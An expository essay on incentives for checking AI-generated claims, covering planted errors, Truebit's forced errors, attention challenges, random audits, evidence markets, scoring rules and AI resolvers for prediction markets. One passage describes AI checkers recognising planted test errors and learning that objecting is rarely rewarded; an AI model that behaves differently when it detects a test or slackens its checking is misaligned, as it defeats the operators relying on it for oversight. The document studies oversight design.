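
Planting errors costs slightly more than a bounty because checkers must also read the planted claims. But the operator can set the payment without knowing the error rate, and checking remains worthwhile even if real errors disappear, which removes the verifier's dilemma. Checkers also earn a steadier income. Someone who examines 100 claims has a 0.6% chance of finding no planted errors, compared with a 37% chance of finding no real errors at a 1% error rate.

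Because the operator knows where the planted errors are, it can also fine checkers who miss them. Mamageishvili and Felten show that a designer who posts false claims can keep checkers working if the share of false claims exceeds c/(R + L), where c is the cost of a check, R is the reward for finding a false claim and L is the loss for missing one. If a check costs $1 and the reward and fine are $10 each, the threshold is 5%. As with fines for missing real errors, the operator would also have to pay a flat fee, here 50 cents per claim, to keep checkers from leaving.

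As in a challenge scheme, the operator also needs a bond to deter checkers from flagging every claim without reading it. If 5% of claims are planted, a bond of just over $1.05 per flag is enough.

Planted errors also let the operator estimate how many real errors remain. If checkers catch 80% of the planted errors and find 80 real ones, there were probably about 100 real errors, of which 20 remain. This works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

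### Simulated workers

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on a statistics problem in which a researcher has an AI model's predictions for a whole dataset and a limited budget for human labels, and wants the most precise estimate possible. In one test, they estimated how many people approved of the US presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election. Another test used protein data.

Under the simple assumptions about effort above, the most precise estimate comes from spending as much on expected bonuses as on flat fees. If the flat fee is 25 cents per label and 5% of tasks are planted, the best bonus is $10.

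The comparison methods paid workers enough to produce an effort level of 0.8. To reach the same precision, planting needed about 80% less money in the election test and about 70% less in the protein test. However, the published algorithm leaves the bonus out of the cost of a label. If the simulations used that figure, they overstate the savings.

All the workers were simulated and chose their effort by the formula, so the tests show how well the statistics work if people respond as predicted, but not whether they would. In one variation, workers responded only 25–75% as strongly as the researchers had assumed, and planting errors still produced more precise estimates than the alternatives. The tests also measured the precision of averages, but an operator looking for individual bugs cares about each error that passes, which an accurate average can hide.

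### Truebit's forced errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner had already proposed planted errors for outsourced computation in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017). Their system, Truebit, lets a customer pay a stranger, called the solver, to run a program, while other strangers check the answer. To avoid the verifier's dilemma, Truebit offers a reward for finding errors and deliberately introduces some.

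The solver has to produce these "forced errors" without letting checkers know when they occur:

1. The solver chooses a secret random number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that commits the solver to the number without revealing it.
2. After running the program, the solver publishes the hashes of a correct answer and an incorrect one.
3. The blockchain then produces a new public random value. Combined with the secret number, it determines whether this task has a forced error, which happens about once in 1,000 tasks. Only the solver can tell.
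4. The solver submits the incorrect answer if the error is forced and the correct one otherwise.
5. Checkers decide whether to challenge. If someone challenges a forced error, the solver reveals the secret number and the correct answer. The checker wins a jackpot, and the customer gets the correct answer.

If a check costs $1, the jackpot must average at least $1,000. Truebit limits each jackpot to a third of the fund that pays for them, so the fund must hold at least $3,000. Customers pay into the fund through a tax that Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500–5,000% of the cost of the task. Someone who spends $1 on a computation would pay another $5 to $50 to have it verified.

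One checker per task should cost only about as much as the task itself. Teutsch and Reitwießner add a large margin because several checkers may share a jackpot and may want extra pay for an irregular income.

The jackpot shrinks when more people claim it, to discourage one person from posing as several checkers. Two checkers who challenge the same forced error receive half each, and three receive a quarter each. In the version in *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), the total halves with each extra checker, so two receive a quarter each. That paper also discusses a gentler, linear reduction.

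In Truebit, the solver produces a right and a wrong answer to each new task, so Truebit doesn't need a stock of tasks with known answers. An operator could similarly ask an AI system to write working code and a version with a bug, but would have to trust that the supposedly working version works.

Truebit also makes planted errors easy to disguise, which is hard to do with code. Checkers initially see only the hash of an answer, and a wrong answer's hash looks just like a right one's, so the solver can use any wrong answer. A planted bug has to look convincing to someone reading the code.

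### Proving that a check took place

Mamageishvili and Felten propose attention challenges, which reward checkers without planting errors. Each checker has a secret key. For each computation, the claimant publishes a random puzzle. The checker feeds the key, the puzzle and the result into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random. If the number is below a threshold, the checker must post a short response; otherwise, they must stay silent. A checker who hasn't done the computation can't tell which to do, and anyone who gets it wrong can lose a deposit.

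Suppose the threshold is set so that a checker must respond with probability P, a correct response earns p, and failing to respond forfeits a deposit L. If posting is free, a checker does better by checking than by not checking when P(p + L) exceeds c, the cost of a check. The checker makes a profit only if Pp exceeds c plus the interest they give up on the deposit. With a $20 payment and an $80 deposit, requiring a response just over 1% of the time gives checkers who stay a reason to do a $1 check. But they earn only about 20 cents per check on average, so they will leave. Requiring a response slightly more than 5% of the time gives them a reason to check and lets them make a profit. Mamageishvili and Felten find that larger, rarer payments bring the operator's average cost down towards the cost of checking, until the payments become too large for the operator to make at once.

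*Looking for Attention* describes a simpler test for blockchain checkers. The claimant combines two hashes into one that summarises the state of all accounts, and posts the result. Occasionally, the system picks a checker at random and requests the two original hashes, which a checker who has processed the transactions will know. A checker who doesn't answer in time pays a fine. If the answer doesn't match the claimant's posted hash, the claimant, the checker or both have made a mistake, and a dispute begins.

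The paper finds that tests in fewer than 1% of rounds and fines below $1,000 can keep all checkers attentive. For example, with a 1% test rate, ten checkers and a $1,000 fine, a checker who never does the work loses an average of $1 per round. Checkers know when the system has picked them, so the deadline has to be too short for them to start the work only then. The hidden lottery in Mamageishvili and Felten's design avoids this problem.

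Neither test carries over easily to judgements about AI outputs. A computation produces a long result that is almost impossible to guess, but a verdict on a piece of code is either "correct" or "wrong". Someone who always guesses "correct" will be right 99% of the time. An operator could instead ask for a detailed log of a fixed set of tests. The log would show that the checker ran those tests, but not that the checker had thought about what the code is supposed to do.

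### Random audits alongside open challenges

The operator can also choose real claims at random and pay someone to redo the work. *TAO* combines these audits with voluntary challenges to catch providers who run a cheaper AI model than the one the customer paid for. Users fund the audits through fees, while challengers pay their own costs and receive part of the provider's penalty if they win.

If audits cover a share φ of claims, challenges cover another share φ_ch, and an examination misses a fraction ε₁ of frauds, the chance of catching a fraud is

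d = (φ + φ_ch)(1 − ε₁).

If a check has a 0.1% chance of missing a fraud (ε₁), audits and challenges must together cover 5.005% of claims to catch 5% of frauds. That can be enough to deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. Honesty is more profitable when the penalty exceeds the amount saved by cheating divided by d − ε₂, where d is the share of frauds caught and ε₂ is the chance of wrongly convicting an honest provider. If cheating saves $2 and 5% of frauds are caught, the penalty must exceed $40 when there are no false convictions, or $50 when 1% of honest providers are wrongly convicted.

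Audits work well as a deterrent but are a poor way to find honest mistakes. If the operator audits 5% of the 10,000 claims at $1 each, it spends $500 and finds about five of the 100 errors. That is still about $100 per error, and about 95 errors remain.

The audits also have to provide most of the coverage. *TAO* treats voluntary challenges as free additional security and sets the penalty so that a challenger profits when fraud has occurred. If a claim is fraudulent, a challenger who spends $1 on a check and receives half the penalty breaks even with a penalty of $2. But if only 1% of claims are fraudulent, the challenger makes 100 checks on average for each success and needs a penalty of $200 to break even. With a smaller penalty, nobody is likely to volunteer, and the audits must reach 5% coverage on their own.

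Auditors have their own reasons to be careless. In *TAO*'s random audits, committee members receive a fee if they approve the provider's work and a share of the penalty if they find fraud. When fraud is rare, a member can approve everything without checking it and still collect the fee almost every time. *TAO* handles this by assuming that most members are honest. An operator who doesn't want to rely on that assumption could plant errors among the audited claims.

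### Why people miss rare errors

People can miss rare errors even when looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

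In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect among radiologists. They added a set of mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set in a separate session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Some of these misses may come from answering too quickly. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the extra misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer.

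Airports already plant errors for their security staff. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This keeps screeners in practice and shows their employer how often they miss something.

In the running example, planting errors would raise the share of wrong claims that checkers see from 1% to about 6%. If people reading code behave like people searching pictures, they would also miss fewer of the real errors, even without a bonus. An AI checker that starts afresh with each claim can't become less attentive after a long run of correct ones. But it could still learn during training that objecting is rarely rewarded, as the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment may have done.

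### When checkers can recognise the planted errors

Planting fails if checkers can tell planted errors from real ones. Suppose a checker can skim the 10,526 claims at no cost and notice something artificial about 80% of the planted errors, while wrongly suspecting 10% of the real claims. The checker pays to examine only the 1,421 suspicious claims. They find 421 planted errors and collect about $8,400, for a profit of about $7,000, but they find only ten of the 100 real errors.

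The operator would see an 80% success rate on planted errors and ten real errors found. It would conclude that the AI system had made only 12 or 13 errors, when it had made 100.

Only 1.2% of the claims that don't look suspicious are planted, so the bonus would have to rise from $20 to about $87 to make these claims worth examining. The operator would then pay about $45,500 for the batch. If the bonus also covered real errors, it would only need to be about $47, and the total would fall to about $29,000. An ordinary $100 bounty for real errors would also make the claims worth examining, and would cost $10,000.

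Yin and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that planting fails only if workers can identify planted tasks perfectly, because any doubt gives them some reason to make an effort. But that effort may be very small. In their model, with a $10 bonus, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.12 if workers think only 1.2% of the ordinary-looking tasks are planted. If a check has a fixed cost, as in the running example, effort can fall to zero. Their simulation of this problem tested only a mild case, in which workers' suspicion of ordinary tasks fell by a fifth.

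AI checkers may be good at telling planted errors from real ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked AI models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. The checker in the example above would score 0.85 on the same scale. The comparison is only rough, because they asked about whole transcripts, and a planted bug can sit inside otherwise genuine work.

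An AI checker that always suspects a test will examine every claim, which is what the operator wants. But planting errors fails when the checker thinks some claims are much more likely to be tests than others.

Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes that the AI system really made and people later corrected, because these look natural. They also suggest adding artificial errors, which are easier to produce in large numbers. Artificial errors don't have to imitate real ones perfectly, as long as finding them takes the same careful reading. In proofreading, for example, a planted mistake could be easier to fix than a real one and still make the worker read the text.

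Old mistakes have drawbacks too. Somebody has already found them, so they are probably easier to find than the ones everyone missed, and the operator would overestimate how many real errors its checkers catch. An AI checker may also have seen the corrected versions during training. As AI systems improve, their mistakes may change, leaving checkers practised at finding kinds that no longer occur.

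### Effects on prices and users

When errors are planted, a claim's market price also reflects the chance that the claim was planted. If traders know that 5% of claims are planted and 1% of the rest are wrong, a contract on an unexamined claim should trade at about 94 cents instead of 99. The lower price makes checking more profitable, so with an LMSR, the operator can cover the cost of a $1 check by setting b at $4.43 instead of $17.86. The most the operator can lose on a wrong claim then falls from $82 to about $12.50. The operator can also settle bets on planted claims from its own records, without a resolver.

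But users can no longer read a price as the chance that a claim is correct. Suppose a checker finds something suspicious and the price falls to 50 cents. Most wrong claims in this market are planted, so if the operator knows that this claim isn't, it should put the chance that it's correct at about 86%. Users see only the 50-cent price. The operator could publish corrected prices, but this would reveal which claims are planted.

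Planting also puts users at risk more directly, because 626 of the 10,526 claims are wrong until the operator withdraws the planted ones. Someone who installs code from this batch before then is about six times as likely to get a bug as they would be without planting. Withdrawing the code may cause further problems if other programmers have already built on it.

The operator can avoid this by releasing claims to users only after checking ends, but this delays every correct claim. In Truebit, the customer waits until the challenge period ends. The operator could also show the planted errors only to a closed group of checkers, but then outsiders couldn't take part. Yin and colleagues' statistical method drops planted tasks from the final estimate and gives the remaining labels more weight.

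Whichever method it chooses, the operator has to withdraw every planted error, including those nobody found. If checkers miss 20% of all errors, 105 planted errors and 20 real ones will remain.

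## Dividing a subsidy among claims, evidence and traders

A $1 check costs the operator about $1 whether the operator pays for it through a market, a bounty or planted errors. An operator with less than $1 per claim has to decide which claims to subsidize, what evidence to buy and which traders to pay.

### Funding half the claims

Suppose there are 1,000 claims, ten of them wrong, and the operator can afford an expected payout of $500. If it spreads the money evenly, a perfect check earns an average of 50 cents but costs the checker $1. The operator could do this with an LMSR, which pays an average of b·H(ε) per perfect check, by setting b at $8.93 on every claim, or with a bounty of $50 per error. Either way, nobody checks, all ten errors pass and the $500 stays unspent.

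The operator does better by drawing 500 claims at random and doubling the payment on each, which raises b to $17.86 or the bounty to $100. Checkers can then cover their costs on all 500 claims, and they find about five of the ten errors.

This advantage depends on checks being all or nothing. If a checker could skim a claim for 50 cents and catch 60% of errors, a bounty of about $83 on every claim would pay for 1,000 skims, and checkers would find six errors for the same $500.

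The draw must come after claimants make their claims. Suppose carelessness saves a claimant $2 per claim and raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. If claimants don't know which half the operator will fund, carelessness raises their chance of being caught in an error by two percentage points. A penalty of just over $100 then makes care worthwhile on every claim, and about five errors go uncaught. If claimants know in advance, they can be careless with the 500 unfunded claims, and about 25 errors go uncaught.

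The draw must also come before checkers choose which claims to examine. A checker who doesn't know which claims carry the bounty expects only 50 cents from each, the same as under the even split. Drawing the sample with a public random value released once the claims are final, like Truebit's, would let everyone confirm that the operator had not picked it by hand.

### When claims differ

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 claims concern an unfamiliar programming language and have a 4% error rate, while the other 800 have a 0.25% error rate. The average number of errors is still ten, but the even split no longer fails if checkers can tell the two kinds of claim apart.

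| Operator's choice | Checks | Errors found | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 bounty on 500 claims drawn at random | 100 | 4 | $400 |
| $50 bounty on every claim | 200 | 8 | $400 |
| $25 bounty on the risky claims, $400 on 300 of the others | 500 | 8.75 | $500 |

A $50 bounty is worth an average of $2 per check on a risky claim and 12.5 cents on a safe one, so checkers choose the risky claims first. The random draw hides half of those claims from them. An operator who can't tell which claims are risky should therefore offer a moderate bounty on every claim and let checkers choose. If the operator can identify them, it should set separate bounties for risky and safe claims, because checkers will accept a $25 bounty on the risky ones.

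Checkers, however, have no reason to favor claims where an error would do more damage. Suppose each of 1,000 claims has a 1% chance of error, and an error costs users $10,000 in 100 of the claims and $100 in the other 900. Without checks, the expected damage is $10,900. Checking 500 claims at random prevents half of it, $5,450. Checking all 100 high-stakes claims and 400 of the rest prevents $10,400. The operator should start with the claims where the error rate times the damage is largest relative to the cost of a check.

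The operator should still draw the last 400 at random. Each ordinary claim then has a 44% chance of being checked, and a penalty of just over $112.50 is enough to deter the careless claimant in the earlier example. If the operator leaves out a whole category of claims and claimants notice, no penalty will deter carelessness in that category.

### Paying for evidence as well as prices

If a price falls from 99 cents to 20, the operator learns that something is probably wrong but not where the bug is. Hossain and colleagues designed evidence markets to pay traders for showing their reasons. In their main example, traders bet on which of several language models is best at a task, and the evidence consists of test questions with answers. For a claim about code, the evidence could be a test that the code fails.

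Traders may submit a probability, evidence or both. Each submission adds to a running total, R, that measures the quality of all the evidence so far. The liquidity parameter b starts at b₀ and falls as R rises. A trader who changes the probability of the eventual outcome from q_old to q_new, while their evidence lowers b from b_old to b_new, receives

b_new ln q_new − b_old ln q_old.

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller b makes the first term less negative. Suppose the price is 50% and a trader's evidence lowers b from $10 to $8. If the trader doesn't change the price, they earn $2 × ln 2 = $1.39 whatever the outcome.

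When we add up all the traders' payments, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in an ordinary LMSR. The operator's loss is at most b₀ ln(1/starting price), or b₀ ln n if the market starts with n equally likely outcomes. Evidence payments therefore don't increase the maximum loss, but they reduce what later traders can earn.

Let x be the fall in b, so that b_new = b_old − x. The trader's expected pay is then

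b_old·D(q_new‖q_old) + x·H(q_new).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average improvement in the logarithmic score when the new probabilities are right. The first part, for belief, is what an ordinary LMSR would pay. The second part, for evidence, is x times the entropy of the trader's own probabilities, which equals −x times their average logarithm. Since entropy is never negative, traders do best to report their true beliefs and submit all their evidence. This result is exact if outside facts settle the market and approximate if the submitted evidence settles it.

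For markets with an outside answer, Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring a submission's quality by asking a language model for its probabilities before and after reading it, and using the divergence between the two as the score. Irrelevant or repeated evidence should leave the probabilities unchanged and earn nothing. Scoring takes time, so the market first charges each trader the most their order could cost and refunds the difference later.

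### Evidence about claims that are probably correct

Evidence earns the most when the outcome is most uncertain. At a price of 99%, a trader who lowers b from $10 to $8 earns 2 cents if the claim is correct and $9.21 if it is wrong, an average of 11 cents, compared with $1.39 at a price of 50%. A perfect checker earns nothing for evidence because their final belief is certain and so has zero entropy. They earn the same whether they show the failing test or not. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this case but consider complete certainty unrealistic, partly because a trader who reports it risks an unlimited loss.

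The evidence part also can't pay for a check that the belief part leaves unfunded. On average, the belief part pays b times the entropy that the check removes. The evidence part pays at most b times the entropy that remains, since b can't fall below zero. Their sum never exceeds b·H(ε), so b must still start at $17.86 or more to cover a $1 check at a 1% error rate. The design still works when most claims are correct, because the belief part can pay for checking, but much of the incentive to disclose evidence disappears.

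An imperfect check leaves some entropy, so the evidence part still pays something. Suppose a checker runs the earlier examination, which catches 90% of errors, and submitting the results halves b. If b starts at $17.86, the checker earns an average of 63 cents for belief and 19 cents for evidence. Covering the full $1 requires a starting b of $21.97, compared with $28.54 for an ordinary LMSR, which reduces the operator's worst-case loss from $131 to $101.

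That saving is probably an overestimate. When a judge already gives the claim a 99% chance of being correct, a clean result barely changes its estimate, while an alarm changes it more than 200 times as much, measured by divergence. If b halves only after alarms, the evidence part of the subsidy in this example falls from 19 cents to 12.

In the version that sells contracts, evidence can also move the price without a trade, because prices depend on b as well as on the contracts outstanding. If the operator creates the 99% starting price by issuing extra "correct" contracts, halving b pushes the price to 99.99%. Someone who submitted a failing test and bought nothing would make the claim look safer. Asking traders for probabilities directly avoids this, because the price then changes only when somebody reports a new probability.

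Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already hold their evidence, and they leave the cost of acquiring it as an open question. Their theorem gives someone with a failing test a reason to submit it, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to write the test.

### When traders wait or mislead

The proofs also apply to only one visit to the market at a time. A trader who can return might gain by hiding what they know or pretending to know something else.

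Suppose b is $17.86 and Alice finds a bug in a claim trading at 99 cents. If she reports it at once, she earns $82. She could instead buy "correct" contracts first, until the displayed chance of error drops from 1% to 0.1%. She loses $41 on that trade, then earns $123 by moving the chance of error up to nearly 100%, which leaves her with the same $82. She makes an extra profit only if someone else pushes the chance of error lower before she reverses her trade. If Bob takes her purchase as evidence that the claim is correct and pushes the chance down to 0.01%, she collects another $41 at his expense. If Bob finds the bug before she returns, he takes the $123 and she is left with the $41 loss.

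Whether traders wait depends on how one piece of evidence affects the value of another. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together. Chen and Waggoner prove that traders whose information meets a strict version of the substitutes definition reveal it as early as they can in every equilibrium, while traders whose information meets a strict version of the complements definition delay as long as they can.

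Two independent checks of the same code behave like substitutes. With b at $28.54, the first checker to reach the market earns $1 on average and the second earns only 38 cents, so both hurry to get there first.

Complements are more troublesome when evidence costs money. Suppose a claim is wrong only if two modules both contain an unusual feature, and each module has a 10% chance of containing it. Alice can examine only the first module and Bob only the second, at $1 each. The operator sets b at $35.71, so that the two reports together earn an average of $2. Alice and Bob each wait for the other to report first, because the first reporter earns an average of only 84 cents, less than the examination costs. The second earns an average of $1.16 and usually has no work to do, because 90% of the time the first report already proves the claim correct.

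To get one of the specialists to start, the operator must raise b to $42.57 and pay an average of $2.38 for work that costs $1.10. A single checker able to examine both modules in turn would do the work for $1.10, with b at $19.64. Operators should therefore avoid dividing a claim among specialists if a generalist can check all of it.

The distinction between substitutes and complements also matters to an operator who buys evidence directly on a fixed budget. Chen and Waggoner show that when pieces of evidence are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can choose a set worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best affordable set. When they are complements, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fraction of that value. The operator can't always fix this by changing the payment formula, because for some information no formula turns the pieces into substitutes.

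### Ostrovsky's theorem

If the evidence eventually reaches the price, waiting only delays the answer. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 when this happens, and *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends the theorem to markets with several contracts. If and only if the contracts are "separable", the price in every equilibrium ends up where it would be if traders had pooled all their evidence. A contract is non-separable if traders can all agree on its expected value in every situation they consider possible while its true value remains uncertain.

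Suppose one module sends distances to another, and each uses either metres or feet. Both units are equally common, and the modules disagree 1% of the time. Alice knows which unit the first module sends, and Bob knows which the second expects. Neither fact alone changes the chance of a mismatch, so both still put it at 1%. The price of the claim that the units match therefore stays at 99 cents even when they don't, although Alice could reveal the error by telling Bob which unit the first module sends.

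The claim about unusual features doesn't have this problem. If Alice finds no such feature, she knows the claim is correct, and if she finds one, she thinks there is some chance that the claim is wrong. Traders can't agree on one value across both cases, so the contract is separable. Traders may delay, but the price eventually reflects what they know.

An operator could fix the metres-and-feet market by adding a contract on which unit the first module sends. Alice would trade on it, and Bob could then work out whether the modules match. An evidence market might not help, because Alice's evidence wouldn't change the judge's estimate for the claim, so she would earn nothing for submitting it.

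*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that Ostrovsky's theorem applies when traders already have their information. If checking a claim costs more than a trader can earn from it, even a separable contract on a wrong claim can stay at 99 cents, because traders have no evidence to trade on.

### Payment formulas that buy effort

Many ordinary scoring rules make honesty the best policy, but they differ in how strongly they reward effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu look for the rule that gives the largest reward for effort when payments must stay within fixed limits. If the agent only chooses whether to make the effort, the best rule is V-shaped. A graph of expected pay against the agent's belief forms a V with its point at the prior, so an agent who has learned nothing expects to earn the least.

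For the imperfect examination in the running example, a V-shaped rule could pay $112 to a checker who reports "probably wrong" and is right, $1.13 to one who reports "probably correct" and is right, and nothing otherwise. A checker who guesses earns $1.12 on average with either report, while one who examines the claim first averages $2.12. The extra dollar covers the cost of the examination. The quadratic rule, a common choice that deducts the squared error of the forecast, would need a maximum payment of about $239 to provide the same extra dollar.

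The rule has drawbacks for an operator. It pays $2.12 for a check that costs $1 unless the operator charges an entry fee, and it rewards a verdict but gives checkers no reason to report an exact probability. It also depends heavily on the prior. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the same payments make the check worth only 9 cents.

Other scoring rules suit work done in small steps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents a result by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg about an expert who must predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin and can practise today, at a fixed cost per toss. They derive an index that measures the expert's average forecast error under any given scoring rule, and find the rule that minimises it. A V-shaped rule would work badly because the expert would stop tossing when further tosses were unlikely to move their forecast to the other side of the prior.

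*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) shows that when one agent handles many tasks, one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result. One adds up a score for each task and caps the total. The other pays the maximum if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise, much like the $158 payment for a block of 100 correct answers. With either rule, an operator can avoid designing a complicated contract for each batch.

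### Liquidity rewards on commercial markets

Commercial prediction markets also divide subsidies among traders, mostly by paying market makers to keep offers open. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, which runs until January 1, 2027, offers $1 to $1,000 per market per day. Kalshi scores open offers once a second by their size and closeness to the best prices, and it pays even if nobody accepts them. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* program samples offers once a minute and penalises distance more steeply. If the limit is 3 cents from the midpoint, an offer 1 cent away counts for 44% of its size and one 2 cents away for 11%. When the price is above 90 cents, as it would be for most AI claims, makers must offer to both buy and sell. Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026), which took effect in its current form on November 10, also samples offers every minute to split a daily pool among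 makers.

These formulas all pay makers regardless of what they know, but open offers can still pay for information indirectly. Suppose a maker offers to buy 103 "correct" contracts at 98 cents on a claim with a 1% chance of error. A perfect checker who finds a bug can sell all of them for about $101, so the offer makes checking worth an average of $1.01. Kalshi's minimum reward of $1 for one day nearly covers the maker's equal average loss. But the reward is paid every day, so if the market stays open for a month, the operator pays the maker $30 to support one check worth about $1, and the maker keeps the $30 even if no checker comes.

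Subsidies do increase a market's depth, meaning the amount people can trade without moving the price much. Polymarket lets anyone add rewards to a market, and Telonex, a data company, describes a sponsor who put about $70,000 into one on whether Jesus Christ would return. The order book filled up within minutes, but there was probably no evidence that the money could have paid anyone to collect.

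Makers can also earn money without rewards. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined about a day of trading in Polymarket's five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin, where makers paid no fees and received no rebates. Regular makers earned a net $45,300, and 91.4% of their profit came from holding positions until settlement rather than from buying low and selling high beforehand. In the paper's model, this profit is a rent that makers earn after driving informed traders away, though it could also mean that the makers were better informed. A maker's profit is therefore weak evidence that a reward has bought information.

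Rewards for volume have a weaker link to information. Kalshi also had a programme, due to end on September 1, 2026, that paid traders up to half a cent per contract. It excluded contracts priced above 97 cents, so it would have paid nothing for trades in a 99-cent claim. Where such a reward does apply, traders earn it whether or not they have looked at anything, as with the flat fee in the 99-cent market. According to The Jerusalem Post, the study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that prices absorb information mostly through the trades of roughly 3% of traders. A payment per contract gives those traders no more than anyone else who trades as much.

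A subsidy for trading can also reward trades that carry no information. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading, in which people rapidly buy and sell the same contracts to create artificial activity, averaged 25% of trading on Polymarket over three years (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned exchanges that volume rewards with steep tiers can lead people to trade solely to reach a target (O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*). It also objected to programmes that guarantee market makers a profit or cover their losses (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*).

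In Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, market makers bid in an auction by naming the smallest reward they would accept for meeting set requirements. An operator of AI claims could ask checkers to bid the same way on each claim it draws, and so learn the cost of a check instead of guessing it. Kalshi can see whether a winning bidder's offers are in the order book, but the operator would still need planted errors or audits to find out whether the winning checker had read the code.

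## Settling bets when the truth is not known

Markets, bounties and audits all pay people according to a resolver's verdict, and most of the calculations so far assume that the resolver never errs. But when few of an AI system's claims are wrong, even a good resolver can make more mistakes than the system does.

### When the resolver makes mistakes

Suppose the resolver judges all 10,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. It catches 90% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct claims. It overturns 90 wrong claims and 198 correct ones, so only 31% of the claims it overturns were wrong. Its verdicts are right 97.9% of the time, while approving every claim would be right 99% of the time.

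| Error rate | Wrong claims overturned | Correct claims overturned | Share of overturned claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Good challengers can protect the resolver from this problem. If perfect checkers choose which claims to dispute, the resolver receives only the 100 wrong ones. It overturns 90 of them and no correct ones. The challengers need slightly more money because they lose one dispute in ten. If the bond and the bounty are equal, each must be at least $125 instead of $100.

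But the bounty goes to anyone who can predict the verdict, whether or not they know the truth. Suppose the resolver is an AI model that always gives the same verdict on the same claim, and anyone can run it for half a cent per claim, roughly the cost Kota reports for an AI resolver built for UMA. Instead of spending $10,000 to check the claims by reading the code, a challenger can run a copy of the resolver on the whole batch for $50 and find the 288 claims it would overturn. At $125 each, disputing them earns $36,000, and more than two-thirds of that is for overturning correct claims.

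Betting markets also reward predicting the resolver's verdict more than knowing the truth. If the resolver judges every claim, a contract that pays $1 when it upholds the claim is worth 97.1 cents before anyone checks. Learning the truth changes that value only to 98 cents if the claim is true, or 10 cents if it is false. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with the liquidity parameter b at $17.86, a perfect check earns an average of 54 cents, instead of the $1 it would earn if the contract settled on the truth. The operator must raise b to $33.07 to cover the cost of the check. Someone who could predict the verdicts exactly would then earn an average of $4.32 per claim, over four times as much as someone who knew the truth.

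### How accurate AI resolvers are

Kota tested a small OpenAI model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B as resolvers on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose outcomes were already known. All three received the same search results. Each model was right 81–82% of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time.

When the models discussed the questions, each reading the others' reasoning and free to change its answer, accuracy fell to 76.1%, below that of any model working alone. Kota attributes this to confident models talking others out of correct answers. Among the questions that both methods handled, only voting was right on 117 and only discussion was right on 37.

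Voting helped so little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Shared mistakes would also make a second opinion less useful to an operator. In the running example, the operator could send the 288 overturned claims to a second, equally good resolver. If its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 85 claims would stay overturned, and 95% of those would really be wrong. If it repeated 77% of the first one's mistakes, about 152 correct claims would stay overturned, and they would still outnumber the wrong ones.

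Accuracy also depended on the topic. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of questions about companies. Kota cites a similar gap in a test by Chainlink Labs, whose single-model resolver scored 99.7% on sports and 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency.

Kota suggests accepting an answer automatically when all three models agree on it with high confidence, and sending the remaining questions to people. The automatic answers would cover 47% of the questions and be right 97.87% of the time. But 41% of the Kalshi questions had the answer "yes", whereas only 1% of the claims in the running example are wrong. A resolver that was right 97.87% of the time on both correct and wrong claims would overturn about two correct claims for every wrong one. Newer models would probably score higher than these three, but a resolver that catches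 90% of errors would still have to overturn fewer than 0.9% of correct claims for most of the claims it overturns to be wrong.

### Paying for a change of mind

An operator without a reliable resolver could settle bets according to what a person believes after hearing the arguments. Katja Grace proposed an early version in *How to buy a truth from a liar*. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from someone who has evidence but may not be honest. The buyer can't pay extra for the truth without already knowing it, so Grace suggests paying every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period.

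An informant who stops while the buyer still believes the wrong answer misses out on another payment, because revealing the remaining evidence would change the buyer's mind once more. The buyer should therefore end up with the right answer, though perhaps without seeing all the evidence.

The buyer may also try to avoid paying by listening to the evidence and then falsely denying that it changed their mind. Grace proposes that the buyer commit to acting or betting on their stated belief. For example, a buyer who still says at the end of the period that the code is correct would have to install it.

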